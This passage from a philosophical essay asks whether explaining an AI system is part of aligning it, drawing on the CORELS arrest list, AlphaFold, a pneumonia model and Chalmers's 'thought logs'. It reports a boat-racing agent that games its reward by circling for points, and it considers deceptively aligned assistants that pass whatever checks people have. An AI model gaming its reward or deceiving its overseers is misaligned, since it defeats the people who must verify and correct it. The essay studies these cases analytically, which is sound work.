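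The case of Kyle Behm shows why Vredenburgh also wants reasons in favour of the decision. Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that applicants without a lawyer in the family would have filed one on the same evidence. To contest the use of a test, people need to know why the employer thinks it is relevant to the job. Such an explanation goes well beyond what the American notice rule requires of lenders.

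An obvious objection to requiring explanations is that a simple one may be too inaccurate to use, an accurate one may be too complicated to follow, and tailoring them to each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh responds by proposing that people get a high-level account of the rules and free help from experts in using it. She describes an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights, and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners publicised the method, recipients could contest their notices without knowing how the program had processed their own files.

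That example is favourable because the program had a simple rule that campaigners could publicise. A neural network may have no such rule, and Vredenburgh would then allow a simpler model to stand in for it, with rules that are only approximately true of the network. An approximate rule could be wrong about the applicant relying on it, so an explanation could meet Vredenburgh's standard without being faithful. She recognises this danger. When an institution distributes serious harms or entitlements, she thinks the right to an explanation excludes procedures that people have no chance of learning to comply with. When it distributes benefits, she allows rougher explanations, provided that everyone is about equally able to use them. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject a general right of this kind as often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

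### Understanding the world through a model

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have considered using deep learning to choose which particle collisions to keep. Their detectors record about 600 million collisions a second, and the sorting software discards all but 100. Creel reports that some physicists called an unexplainable sorter "a nightmare". They have two different aims. They want to understand the model so that they can check it, and they want to use it to understand something else, in this case physics.

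The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that scientists' understanding of a phenomenon is limited less by a model's opacity than by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. For example, a network that detects skin cancer in photographs of moles and one that predicts criminality from photographs of faces may be equally opaque. Dermatologists have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, but nobody has comparable evidence about faces and crime. Publishing every weight in the second network would not provide that evidence.

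According to Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2025), Sullivan compares machine-learning models to the toy models that scientists use and holds that they explain only how a phenomenon could come about until researchers reduce link uncertainty. Jensen questions whether this is the right account of what machine-learning models offer. Greif has a different objection. He thinks Sullivan treats simplification as the aim of scientific modelling, when it is only one way of making a phenomenon accessible.

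Sullivan seems right that a transparent model can teach people very little. Creel discusses a model from political science in which a strong economy predicts that the party in power will win re-election. The model is fully transparent and the correlation is fairly robust, but political scientists don't have a satisfying theory of elections until somebody works out the process behind it.

It is less clear that a scientist can ignore the inside of a model altogether. If understanding cancer means being able to say why a mole is malignant, someone has to find out which features of the photograph the network used and whether they are related to the disease. Sullivan has since accepted part of this. She writes that what matters is the higher-level features a model relies on, rather than its inner details. Finding those features still requires a partial explanation of the model, though behavioural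 methods might be enough.

### The case against needing explanations

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that there is a single black box problem to solve. She argues that words like "interpretable" lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms, and that it is better to ask what people want interpretability for. In her view, they can often achieve those goals in other ways.

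Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, goes through Krishnan's examples. People may want to know whether they are justified in believing an algorithm's output, but on some respectable theories of knowledge, a good track record is enough. They may want to prevent discrimination, which they can do largely by examining outcomes and training data. Or they may want to know what to do when a doctor and an algorithm disagree. In that case, Krishnan thinks it helps to find out whether the two rely on the same indicators, which researchers can do by testing the algorithm without following its steps. She makes exceptions for science that seeks causal explanations and for cases where the public won't accept an opaque system.

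Buijsman largely concedes the point about discrimination, but adds that explanations might still catch what the statistics miss. He is less convinced about disagreement, because when two people reach different conclusions from the same facts, others ask for their reasons, and a list of the facts they considered is a poor substitute. He also points out that a generally accurate algorithm can go badly wrong on unusual cases, and that software that flags these cases can't distinguish a sensible extrapolation from an outlandish one.

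Krishnan's alternatives are closer to explanation than her title suggests. Testing an algorithm to see which features it tracks is behavioural interpretability, which counts as explanation in Chalmers's broad sense. Her argument counts against the need to follow a system's internal steps, but it leaves open whether people need to know what the system is responding to. Her treatment of disagreement suggests that they sometimes do.

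Alex John London draws his argument from medicine. As Buijsman recounts it, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and that the mechanism of lithium, a mood stabiliser used for half a century, remains uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible theories that turned out to be false. The best evidence for a treatment is that it works in randomised trials, and London would judge algorithms the same way.

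Buijsman replies that a diagnostic algorithm, unlike a pill, makes decisions or helps to make them, and that doctors can explain their decisions even when they can't explain how the drug works. This reply is limited, because if the doctor's explanation is that lithium helped similar patients in trials, it appeals to a track record, which an algorithm can also have. Buijsman admits that people may value their doctors more for reliability than for their reasons. His stronger point is that London's own cases of harmful theories show why it matters whether a decision rested on good grounds.

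Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue more generally that transparency cannot be what justifies trust in an opaque algorithm. Suppose engineers use a tool to explain the algorithm. Anyone who relies on the tool needs a reason to think its explanation is correct. If the tool is opaque too, they need another tool to explain it, and so on without end. Durán and Jongsma turn instead to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can say why the process is reliable.

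Buijsman separates two worries. The first is that the explanation tool P might itself be a black box, but most such tools involve no machine learning and their workings are known. The second is that people might fully understand P and still not know whether it describes the model A correctly. This is a real problem for tools that replace a complicated model with a simple approximation, but not for every tool. Anyone with access to A can check a counterfactual explanation by making the change it describes and seeing whether the output reverses. So the regress can stop, at least for some modest explanations. At most, Buijsman has shown that these arguments leave room for requiring explanations. He does not claim to have shown that explanations are required, and he does not try to refute reliabilism.

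Robbins argues that explainable machine learning would make itself redundant. To judge whether an algorithm's reasons are acceptable, people must already know which reasons are acceptable, so they could write those reasons into an ordinary program. Buijsman answers that people can recognise a cat, or a good driver, without being able to write down the rules. If people can also recognise good reasons that they cannot specify, explanations matter for alignment too, because they let people check a system against wishes they could not have turned into an objective.

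The sceptics' case is strongest where people can check the outputs and the system will keep operating in conditions like those it was tested in. People can then know that the system does what they want without explaining it, which supports evidential independence. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote links part of the problem with opaque medical models to the second condition, since opacity can make it harder to ensure that a model generalises. A track record is evidence about the situations it covers, and the maze agent's track record covered only red doors.

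### Where the system's goals come in

Humphreys's definition does not mention goals, but its "epistemically relevant elements" can include them. Zednik explicitly allows explanations that cite reasons, and gives the example of a string of digits in a computer that might represent a goal state. Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems partly in terms of their goals. An assistant's goal is a relevant element for somebody who wants to know whether it is trying to help, and the assistant remains opaque to that person until they know the goal. The bank teller who only wants the right date format does not need to know it. Whether removing opacity also reveals a system's goals therefore depends on who wants the explanation.

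Sullivan's account of scientific understanding gives them a smaller role. Link uncertainty concerns the evidence connecting a model with the world. A biologist might learn something about a disease from a network that an insurer trained to predict costs, if other evidence supported the connection between the network and the disease. Nobody would need to decide whether the network was aligned with anyone.

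*The Right to Explanation* is much concerned with goals, but mainly the institution's. Suppose the employers who rejected Behm wanted to hire only people who did well on the personality test, and their software ranked applicants accordingly. The software would have been aligned by Dung's definition, because it did what its designers were trying to make it do. Behm would still have had a claim to an explanation, which would have been useful to him mainly for challenging what the employers wanted. Making the software follow their wishes more closely would not have helped him. His complaint would be about alignment only if the applicants' standards counted too, or if the employers' own values included giving reasons to the people they reject.

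## Systems that are aligned but unexplained, or explained but misaligned

The bank's one-page points table and its inscrutable but well-behaved network are both invented, and it is easy to invent a system with whatever properties an argument needs. But real systems of both kinds exist. The clearest examples date from the mid-1990s to 2021 and are far narrower than current chatbots, so they are poor evidence about AI today. They can still establish that the two problems are logically independent, because that is a claim about what is possible.

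### A rule list for predicting arrests

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints the whole of a machine-learning model that predicts whether police will arrest someone within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. If not, but the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
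3. If neither rule applies but the person has more than three priors, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The program that found these rules, CORELS, searches for the list that minimises

(share of past cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. At λ = 0.01, a rule has to reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found the best possible list in under a minute. Rudin compares that list with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and its formula is a trade secret, yet the two have similar false positive and false negative rates on the Broward County data.

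Rudin presents the list as an argument for readable models, and it is a good argument. Anyone can work out that the list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 45-year-old with three prior offenses. A defendant could catch a clerical mistake in his own case. With COMPAS, by contrast, a typing error rate of 1% would put at least one mistake in more than half of all questionnaires.

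But a court deciding on bail wants to know who will commit another crime, while the list predicts who will be arrested. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied the gap between offending and arrest for violent crime, using about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Arrest rates varied widely by place and type of offence. Within a state, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault they generally arrested White offenders more often, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. Earlier research suggests that, by contrast, racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for drug and traffic offences. Two people who are equally likely to offend again can therefore have different chances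 of arrest, and which of them the list rates as too high a risk depends on the crime and the place.

So the list is fully explained but misaligned for a court that wants to predict crime, because it predicts arrests. That would be true even if CORELS had found a list that never made a mistake. A police department that wanted to forecast how many people it would book could use the same four lines without any misalignment.

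Readers can tell from the list that the proxy is arrests, since the word "arrest" is in every line. But they can't tell how far arrests depart from crimes. Because that depends on policing, Fogliato and colleagues had to look for it in police records.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the boat-racing agent in Gabriel's table of targets. OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a game in which most people try to finish a race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet its average score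 was 20% higher than that of human players.

DeepMind (2020) explains the circling by treating the points as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to a goal. A shaping reward can change which behaviour scores best unless it is "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the designer gives every position s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, a move from s to s′ then earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A boat that sails round a loop and returns to where it started earns

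[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(sₙ)] = 0,

so it has nothing to gain from circling. CoastRunners pays for three targets on every lap and takes nothing back.

This explanation is satisfying, and it doesn't require looking inside the agent's network. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), which accompanies a book by LaCroix, accordingly classifies the boat as a case of misaligned objectives, with points as a proxy for winning.

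### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Measuring a single protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind built AlphaFold, a neural network, to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports AlphaFold's results in CASP14, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have recently worked out but not yet made public. AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

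AlphaFold's designers wanted correct positions for a protein's atoms, and the main training penalty measured how far the predicted positions were from the true ones. This objective is still a proxy, because Jumper and colleagues say that AlphaFold learns to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, and some proteins change shape with their surroundings. But few systems have an objective this close to what people want.

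The workings were much less clear. The engineers knew the network's design, which included some knowledge of geometry and evolution, but not what training had added to it. To find out, they froze the network and attached a separate output module to each of its 48 blocks, which gave them 192 intermediate shapes over four passes. For one protein, the final shape appeared within the first few layers. For a difficult one from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging the pieces through most of its layers. The intermediate shapes show how the prediction developed, but they don't explain why any piece moved. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) points out that scientists know of no general principle of protein folding, so if AlphaFold contains one, nobody has been able to extract it.

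Researchers have since explained some of what networks like this one do. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) examined OpenFold, a faithful reimplementation of the 2021 AlphaFold, and two other folding networks. They took internal states from a run on a protein containing a hairpin (two strands side by side, joined by a turn) and copied them into a run on a protein with a helix in the same place, or the reverse. Copying all the relevant states transferred the shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts. They then copied states from one block at a time. In OpenFold, states describing individual amino acids had most effect in early blocks, and states describing pairs of amino acids had more effect later. The early blocks seem to pass on chemical information, such as electric charge, and the later ones to work out distances. When Lu and colleagues altered early states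 as though two neighbouring helices had opposite charges, hairpins formed, as one would expect if the network treats opposite charges as attracting.

*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) represents part of ESMFold, one of the other two networks, as a circuit of named concepts. Known biochemistry supports about 73% of the circuit's links. The rest could be unfamiliar biochemistry, mistakes by the network, or mistakes in the interpretation.

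Later explanations of AlphaFold did not make its 2021 predictions any more accurate or any closer to what its designers wanted.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One of the methods produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

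The data did show this, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The model had learned the risk to asthmatics who get intensive care, but the hospitals wanted to know the risk to a patient nobody had yet decided to admit, and for asthmatics that risk is much higher. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home the people whom intensive care had been keeping alive.

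Ordinary accuracy tests would not have caught the problem. Researchers normally test a model on patients they held back from training, but those patients had received the same care as the training patients. A model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would therefore have scored better on the test, much as the boat scored better by circling.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The researchers assumed that if the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks had too. They knew ways to correct that, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women had also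 received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The project used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same asthma pattern but kept it in a single weight that anybody could change.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, covering 14,199 patients, with a model of the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

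Each f in the first sum is a curve showing how one fact about the patient, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The second sum covers ten pairs of facts that matter in combination. Doctors can view every term as a graph. The model's AUC (0.858) was slightly better than that of logistic regression (0.843) and of random forests (0.846), which are much harder to read. The model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a doctor could delete or redraw that term. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients got earlier or more aggressive care as well.

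Recognizing the fault still required knowing that asthma is dangerous for a person with pneumonia. The graph for chronic lung disease is just as easy to read, but Caruana and colleagues would want to investigate further before changing it. Someone could also have found the fault in a neural network by giving it the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the predicted risks. But they would have had to think of testing asthma first, whereas someone reading the rules could come across it by going down the list.

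The cases fill all four corners of a table:

| | People could explain it | Nobody could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | The 2015 pneumonia model after repair, if no similar fault remains | AlphaFold in 2021 |
| Misaligned | The re-arrest list, for a court that wants to predict crime; the boat agent; the pneumonia rules | The 1990s pneumonia networks, if they learned what the rules did |

Logical independence needs only the top right and bottom left corners, and both have an occupant without an "if" about its workings.

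### Explained at what level?

A sceptic could object that the table uses two standards of explanation. The boat agent counts as explained because people know what its training rewarded, but people also know what AlphaFold's training rewarded, since Jumper and colleagues published the formula. By that standard, AlphaFold is explained too, and the top right corner is empty. If an explanation has to cover the mechanism, the boat agent belongs on the right with the other neural networks.

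The objection is correct about the boat. The way to meet it is to specify the level of explanation and keep to it:

| | What training rewarded | What the outputs respond to | The internal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest list | Known | Known | Known |
| Boat agent | Known | Partly known | Unknown |
| AlphaFold in 2021 | Known | Partly known | Mostly unknown |
| 1990s pneumonia networks | Known | Mostly unknown | Unknown |
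| 2015 pneumonia model | Known | Known | Known |

Judged by whether their internal steps are explained, the re-arrest list is explained but misaligned, and AlphaFold was unexplained but aligned. These two cases are enough to show that alignment and explainability are logically independent, so the argument doesn't need the boat example.

The boat matters more at the level of what training rewarded, where the two problems are much more closely connected. DeepMind explains the circling by saying that the agent got points for hitting targets when the designers wanted it to finish the race. That explanation also fully describes how the objective was misaligned, though it does not yet provide a remedy. None of the five systems is aligned but unexplained at this level, because their builders knew what they had trained them on. One would have to imagine an example, such as a biologist who finds AlphaFold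 on an unlabelled disk and discovers that it gives the right protein shapes.

An explanation at one level can also be wrong about another. The boat agent may have been pursuing points, or it may have learned a habit of turning in that particular lagoon, and the reward alone does not show which. Someone could find out by moving the targets, but OpenAI's post describes no such test. Similarly, an explanation that fits a program's outputs can be wrong about its internal steps. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race was one of the predictors, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that a formula can reproduce a program's outputs while using quite different inputs. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so COMPAS could produce this pattern without using race.

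### Alignment that people can check

A second objection is that AlphaFold can be called "aligned" only because laboratories can measure proteins. This does not refute logical independence, because each predicted shape in CASP14 was already right or wrong when the network produced it, and people used the measurements to find out which. The objection does show how much of the evidence came from outside the network. *Of Opaque Oracles* uses the 2021 AlphaFold to argue that scientists can rely on an opaque system once such evidence has established its reliability, without needing to trust someone who understands it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues similarly that opacity need not prevent justified breakthroughs, because discovering a result is separate from justifying it. London's argument about aspirin and lithium has the same form.

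In practice, though, people check very few of AlphaFold's predictions. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* reports that AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million structures by 2024, while the Protein Data Bank held about 170,000 in 2020. Most scientists take the predictions at face value. In drug discovery, they eventually test the drug, but usually not the predicted protein shape they started from. The paper compares this to a lottery, where knowing the odds is not the same as knowing that a particular ticket will lose. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) holds that the predictions speed up experiments but cannot replace them.

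AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a structure it predicts. Across 10,795 protein chains newer than its training data, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.76. The score helps scientists decide which predictions to trust, but the same opaque network produces both the prediction and the score.

Some results outside the usual tests are less reassuring. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) reports that deliberately chosen mutations can leave the predicted shape unchanged when it should physically change, and that the confidence scores can fail too. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025) tested models that predict a protein together with an attached small molecule. It altered the binding site so that the molecule should no longer fit or stick, but the models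 often put it there anyway.

Whether failures like these count as misalignment depends on what people wanted. If they wanted correct shapes for natural proteins, these are inaccuracies on unusual inputs, like the loan model's mistakes about farmers. But a drug designer may want predictions that follow from the chemistry, and benchmark scores don't show whether AlphaFold's do. *AlphaInterp* (2026) asks whether AlphaFold 3, a later version, has learned biophysical principles or mainly matches new proteins to old ones, since tools built on it will rely on whichever it does. AlphaFold belongs in the top right corner if people wanted only correct shapes for natural proteins, but nobody could have said in 2021 where it belonged if they wanted predictions that follow from the chemistry.

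LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* defines alignment structurally, so even a system with a perfect objective can be misaligned if people cannot effectively monitor or verify its outputs. An opponent could also use this definition to argue that no unexplained system is aligned, but people can verify AlphaFold's outputs for the proteins that laboratories can measure. LaCroix allows that a nearly transparent system can be misaligned if it serves one group at the expense of others. He describes objectives and information as analytically separable, so improving one does not guarantee improving the other, but adds that each affects the other in real deployments.

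One counterexample refutes the claim that a system must be explained to be aligned, but it does not show how often the two go together. AlphaFold was also unusually easy to check, because a protein's structure does not depend on anybody's wishes, laboratories can measure it, and the task stays the same from one protein to the next. People have no such measurements for checking an assistant that plans a merger or runs a research programme, and the flaws in a bad plan may take years to appear. If the assistant were deceptively aligned, it would pass whatever checks people did have. The pneumonia case is no easier to extend to other systems, since doctors could find the asthma rule in a model of only 56 graphs.

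## Arguments that explaining a system is part of aligning it

AlphaFold was aligned but unexplained in 2021 only if its designers wanted nothing more than correct shapes for natural proteins. Some philosophers expect more from an aligned system than correct outputs, or understand the alignment problem more broadly, and their views supply four arguments that explaining a system is part of aligning it. Checking the brakes is part of servicing a car, but a car may run perfectly well with unchecked brakes. To refute logical independence, an argument has to show a stronger connection than this. It has to show that a system can't count as aligned unless it is explained, just as a figure can't count as a square unless it has four sides.

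### Opacity as a source of misalignment

LaCroix (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, borrows the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). For example, a car owner hires a mechanic who would earn more by replacing a part that still works, and she can't tell whether it does. If she knew everything he knows, she could agree to pay only for repairs the car needed, and his preference for selling her more would hardly matter. But a mechanic who wants exactly what she wants could still do the wrong repair if she forgot to tell him that she is selling the car next week. In the economic model, conflicting aims are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for trouble, and much depends on what each person knows.

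*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* carries this over to AI. LaCroix defines the alignment problem as one that arises when a person delegates a task to an AI system. It can arise whenever the system's objective function is misaligned with the person's true objective, or there is an informational asymmetry between them. LaCroix describes three "axes" along which things can go wrong: objectives, information, and principals. He includes principals because a system usually affects many people who want different things. The book covers opacity, explainability and interpretability in its chapter on the information axis.

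The argument from this definition is short:

1. An alignment problem can arise whenever someone delegates a task to an AI system and lacks important information about it.
2. People who cannot explain a system lack important information about it.
3. So a lack of explanation can give rise to an alignment problem, and supplying the explanation is part of dealing with it.

LaCroix takes three kinds of information gap from economics.

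| Gap | With a mechanic | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Non-verifiability | The owner can see that the repair is bad but can't prove it to a court | Neither the user nor a third party can verify that the outputs meet the intended objective |
| Moral hazard (hidden action) | The owner can't watch the mechanic at work | People can't observe the system's internal operations, so its behaviour can depart from their goals unnoticed |
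| Adverse selection (hidden information) | The owner can't judge the mechanic's skill before hiring him | People adopt a system without knowing its capabilities or internal characteristics |

The opacity of neural networks belongs mainly in the bottom row, because developers and users take on an "agent" whose workings they don't understand. But better explanations could help with all three gaps.

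The axes also affect one another. LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Police want less crime, but the software learns from past arrests, which reflect where officers have been as well as where crimes happen. It sends more officers to places that already had many, those officers make more arrests, and the arrests go into the next version's data. Residents of those places are the least able to correct the model. Progress on one axis can also make another worse. A better objective may require more data or a more complicated training process, which can make the system harder to understand.

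In the book review *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, Nyrup (2026) accepts much of this, including that many problems with AI arise when people delegate tasks to it and that a lack of information is one important source of them. But Nyrup would keep the name "value alignment problem" for the objectives axis and treat it as one kind of delegation problem, with opacity as another. To Nyrup, the wider usage seems to stretch the term too far from its ordinary meaning, especially on the principals axis. Suppose a child dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. That is a grave injustice, but it is odd to call it a delegation problem when part of the injustice is that nobody included her in any delegation.

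Nyrup also doubts the analogy with economics. A mechanic usually knows more about his own work than the car's owner does, so the owner can look for a contract that rewards honesty. An AI system may hold no record of what it does or can do, and even if it holds one, it may be unable to use that record as a person would. If a neural network holds no account of its own workings, somebody has to examine the network to get the missing information.

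I​t seems to me a fair criticism of the analogy, but it does less damage to the definition.

LaCroix says an informational asymmetry occurs when the principal lacks the knowledge needed to assess, verify or predict the agent's behaviour. This can happen whether or not the agent has that knowledge.

The wider definition doesn't make the two problems identical, so the disagreement over the name matters less than it might appear. LaCroix calls the axes analytically separable, which is close to calling them logically independent. Under the definition, missing information also means only that a problem "can arise", so a system can be opaque without being misaligned. Consistent with this, LaCroix's 2026 paper gives AlphaFold as an example of comparatively easy alignment, because its target is narrow and its objective is easy to formalise, although LaCroix describes deep neural networks in general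 as largely inscrutable.

LaCroix matches the information axis with inner alignment, but the match fits badly. The robot's goal, corner B, was wrong whether or not its makers knew, and their ignorance only kept them from correcting it.

### Knowing what a system believes and wants

Chalmers gives a reason for explaining AI systems that doesn't depend on how widely anyone uses the word "alignment":

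1. To make an AI system safe, people need to know its goals and its beliefs about the world.
2. Finding out a system's goals and beliefs is interpreting it, which is a way of explaining it.
3. So making an AI system safe involves explaining it.

Philosophers call beliefs and desires *propositional attitudes* because each is an attitude towards a proposition, something that can be true or false. Chalmers wants researchers to identify these attitudes in AI systems, a project he calls propositional interpretability, and he thinks that anything less could miss what matters for safety. If researchers find the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a network, the network might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a lending system might represent that members of some group are often denied loans either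 as an accurate belief about the past or as a goal.

Many people doubt that AI systems have beliefs or desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein address the question by examining a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. Chalmers thinks safety researchers can proceed without settling it. He proposes "generalized" attitudes for AI, which a system can have whether or not it has a mind. A thermostat, for example, represents the current temperature and has a target temperature.

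The project has a precedent in radical interpretation, the task of working out someone's beliefs, desires and language from scratch. Donald Davidson, who named it in 1973, allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. In a reply the following year, David Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including those about the inside of his head, but no initial knowledge of what Karl thinks, wants or means. Lewis admitted that this was not a real-life task. It is closer to being one for a neural network, since engineers can record the network's weights, internal activity, inputs and outputs, and training history. Chalmers calls the new version computational interpretation.

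Inferring attitudes from such facts requires a theory of what makes an internal state mean one thing rather than another. According to Chalmers, most theories appeal to information, use, or both. On an information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, so cells in the visual system that respond to edges represent edges. On a use principle, what a state represents depends on what it leads to. On the classic use principle for desires, a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

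Chalmers's goal is a *thought log*, a running record of a system's attitudes. His own sample comes from a chess program that wants to win, gives a certain queen move an 80% chance of winning, adopts that move as a goal, and makes it. The two assistants who came home with apples, one to please its operator and the other for the shop's commission, might have logs like these:

| Entry | The first assistant | The second assistant |
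|---|---|---|
| Goal | My operator has fruit he likes | I earn a commission |
| Judgement | He likes apples (credence 0.9) | The shop pays commission on apples (credence 0.9) |
| Goal | I buy apples | I buy apples |
| Action | Buys apples | Buys apples |

Chalmers suggests an extension, *reason logging*, which would add links showing that the entries in the first two rows led to those in the third. A complete log is probably impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers would settle for logging the attitudes that are active or important.

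Nobody had a tool like this in early 2025, when Chalmers reviewed the main methods. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when they gave it the start of a sentence about a tower in Rome, it didn't supply the Eiffel Tower's name, so the edit had not produced a robust belief. In another, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a different position, the network made moves that suited the altered board, which is good evidence that it represented the board. But training a probe requires knowing the right answers in advance, which is easy for Othello and hard for most of what an assistant deals with.

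Sparse auto-encoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features, don't need such a list. One study with up to 34 million features found one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified that feature, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. This method finds concepts more readily than whole propositions. Written reasoning already states propositions, but it can be false or leave out what mattered. For alignment, the main limitation is that several of these methods look for something like belief, and Chalmers finds it unclear how to extend them to goals.

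Even a perfect log would not settle whether the two problems are logically independent, because the first premise is about what people need to *know*. The first assistant was trying to please its operator before anybody logged anything, just as the brakes were sound before the mechanic looked at them. Chalmers's argument therefore bears on evidential independence. It also bears on practical independence, because the alignment problem includes building such assistants, and developers who can't tell which of the two assistants they have made don't know whether to keep training it.

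How much explanation developers need is a separate question. Davidson's interpreter interprets Karl without looking inside his head. If developers could discover an assistant's goals by changing the shop's commission and watching what the assistant buys, they would be doing behavioural interpretability and wouldn't have to examine its weights. So the second premise is easy to accept partly because it requires so little explanation. Researchers disagree about whether behaviour is ever enough to identify a system's goals, and there are proofs that it can leave them undetermined.

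The 2026 conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises an older worry that two incompatible interpretations of an agent might make equally good sense of what it does and how it is organised. In Davidson's tradition, the correct interpretation is the one that does this best. If two did it equally well, a thought log would depend partly on the interpreter's choices, and there might be no unique series of beliefs and desires to record.

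This is a problem for Chalmers, but also for the reply to him, which assumes that the first assistant had a definite goal before anybody asked. If there is no fact about which of two goals it has, there may be no fact about whether it is aligned in Christiano's sense. And if having a goal just means being best understood as having it, a system that no possible interpreter could make sense of would have no goals, and so could not be trying to help anyone. That connection really is like the one between a square and its four sides. But it is still weaker than the argument needs, because it requires only that a good interpretation exists, not that anyone has found it.

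*Externalist* theories pose a further complication for anyone who hopes to find a system's goals entirely inside it. They hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. The usual example is a planet whose lakes contain another liquid that looks and tastes like water. Its inhabitants' thoughts would be about that liquid, even if their heads were just like ours inside. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) uses such theories as a basis for interpreting AI, though it concludes that philosophers still need to examine the changing goals of AI systems more closely. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment, or settling for descriptions that don't depend on it, such as "the clear liquid around here". If externalism is right, someone with only a network's weights might know everything about how it pursues its goal and still not know what the goal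 is about.

### Acting for the right reasons

A more ambitious argument builds reasons into alignment itself:

1. A system is aligned only if it does the right thing for the right reasons.
2. A system does something for the right reasons only if somebody can identify its reasons.
3. To identify a system's reasons is to explain its behaviour.
4. So a system is aligned only if somebody can explain its behaviour.

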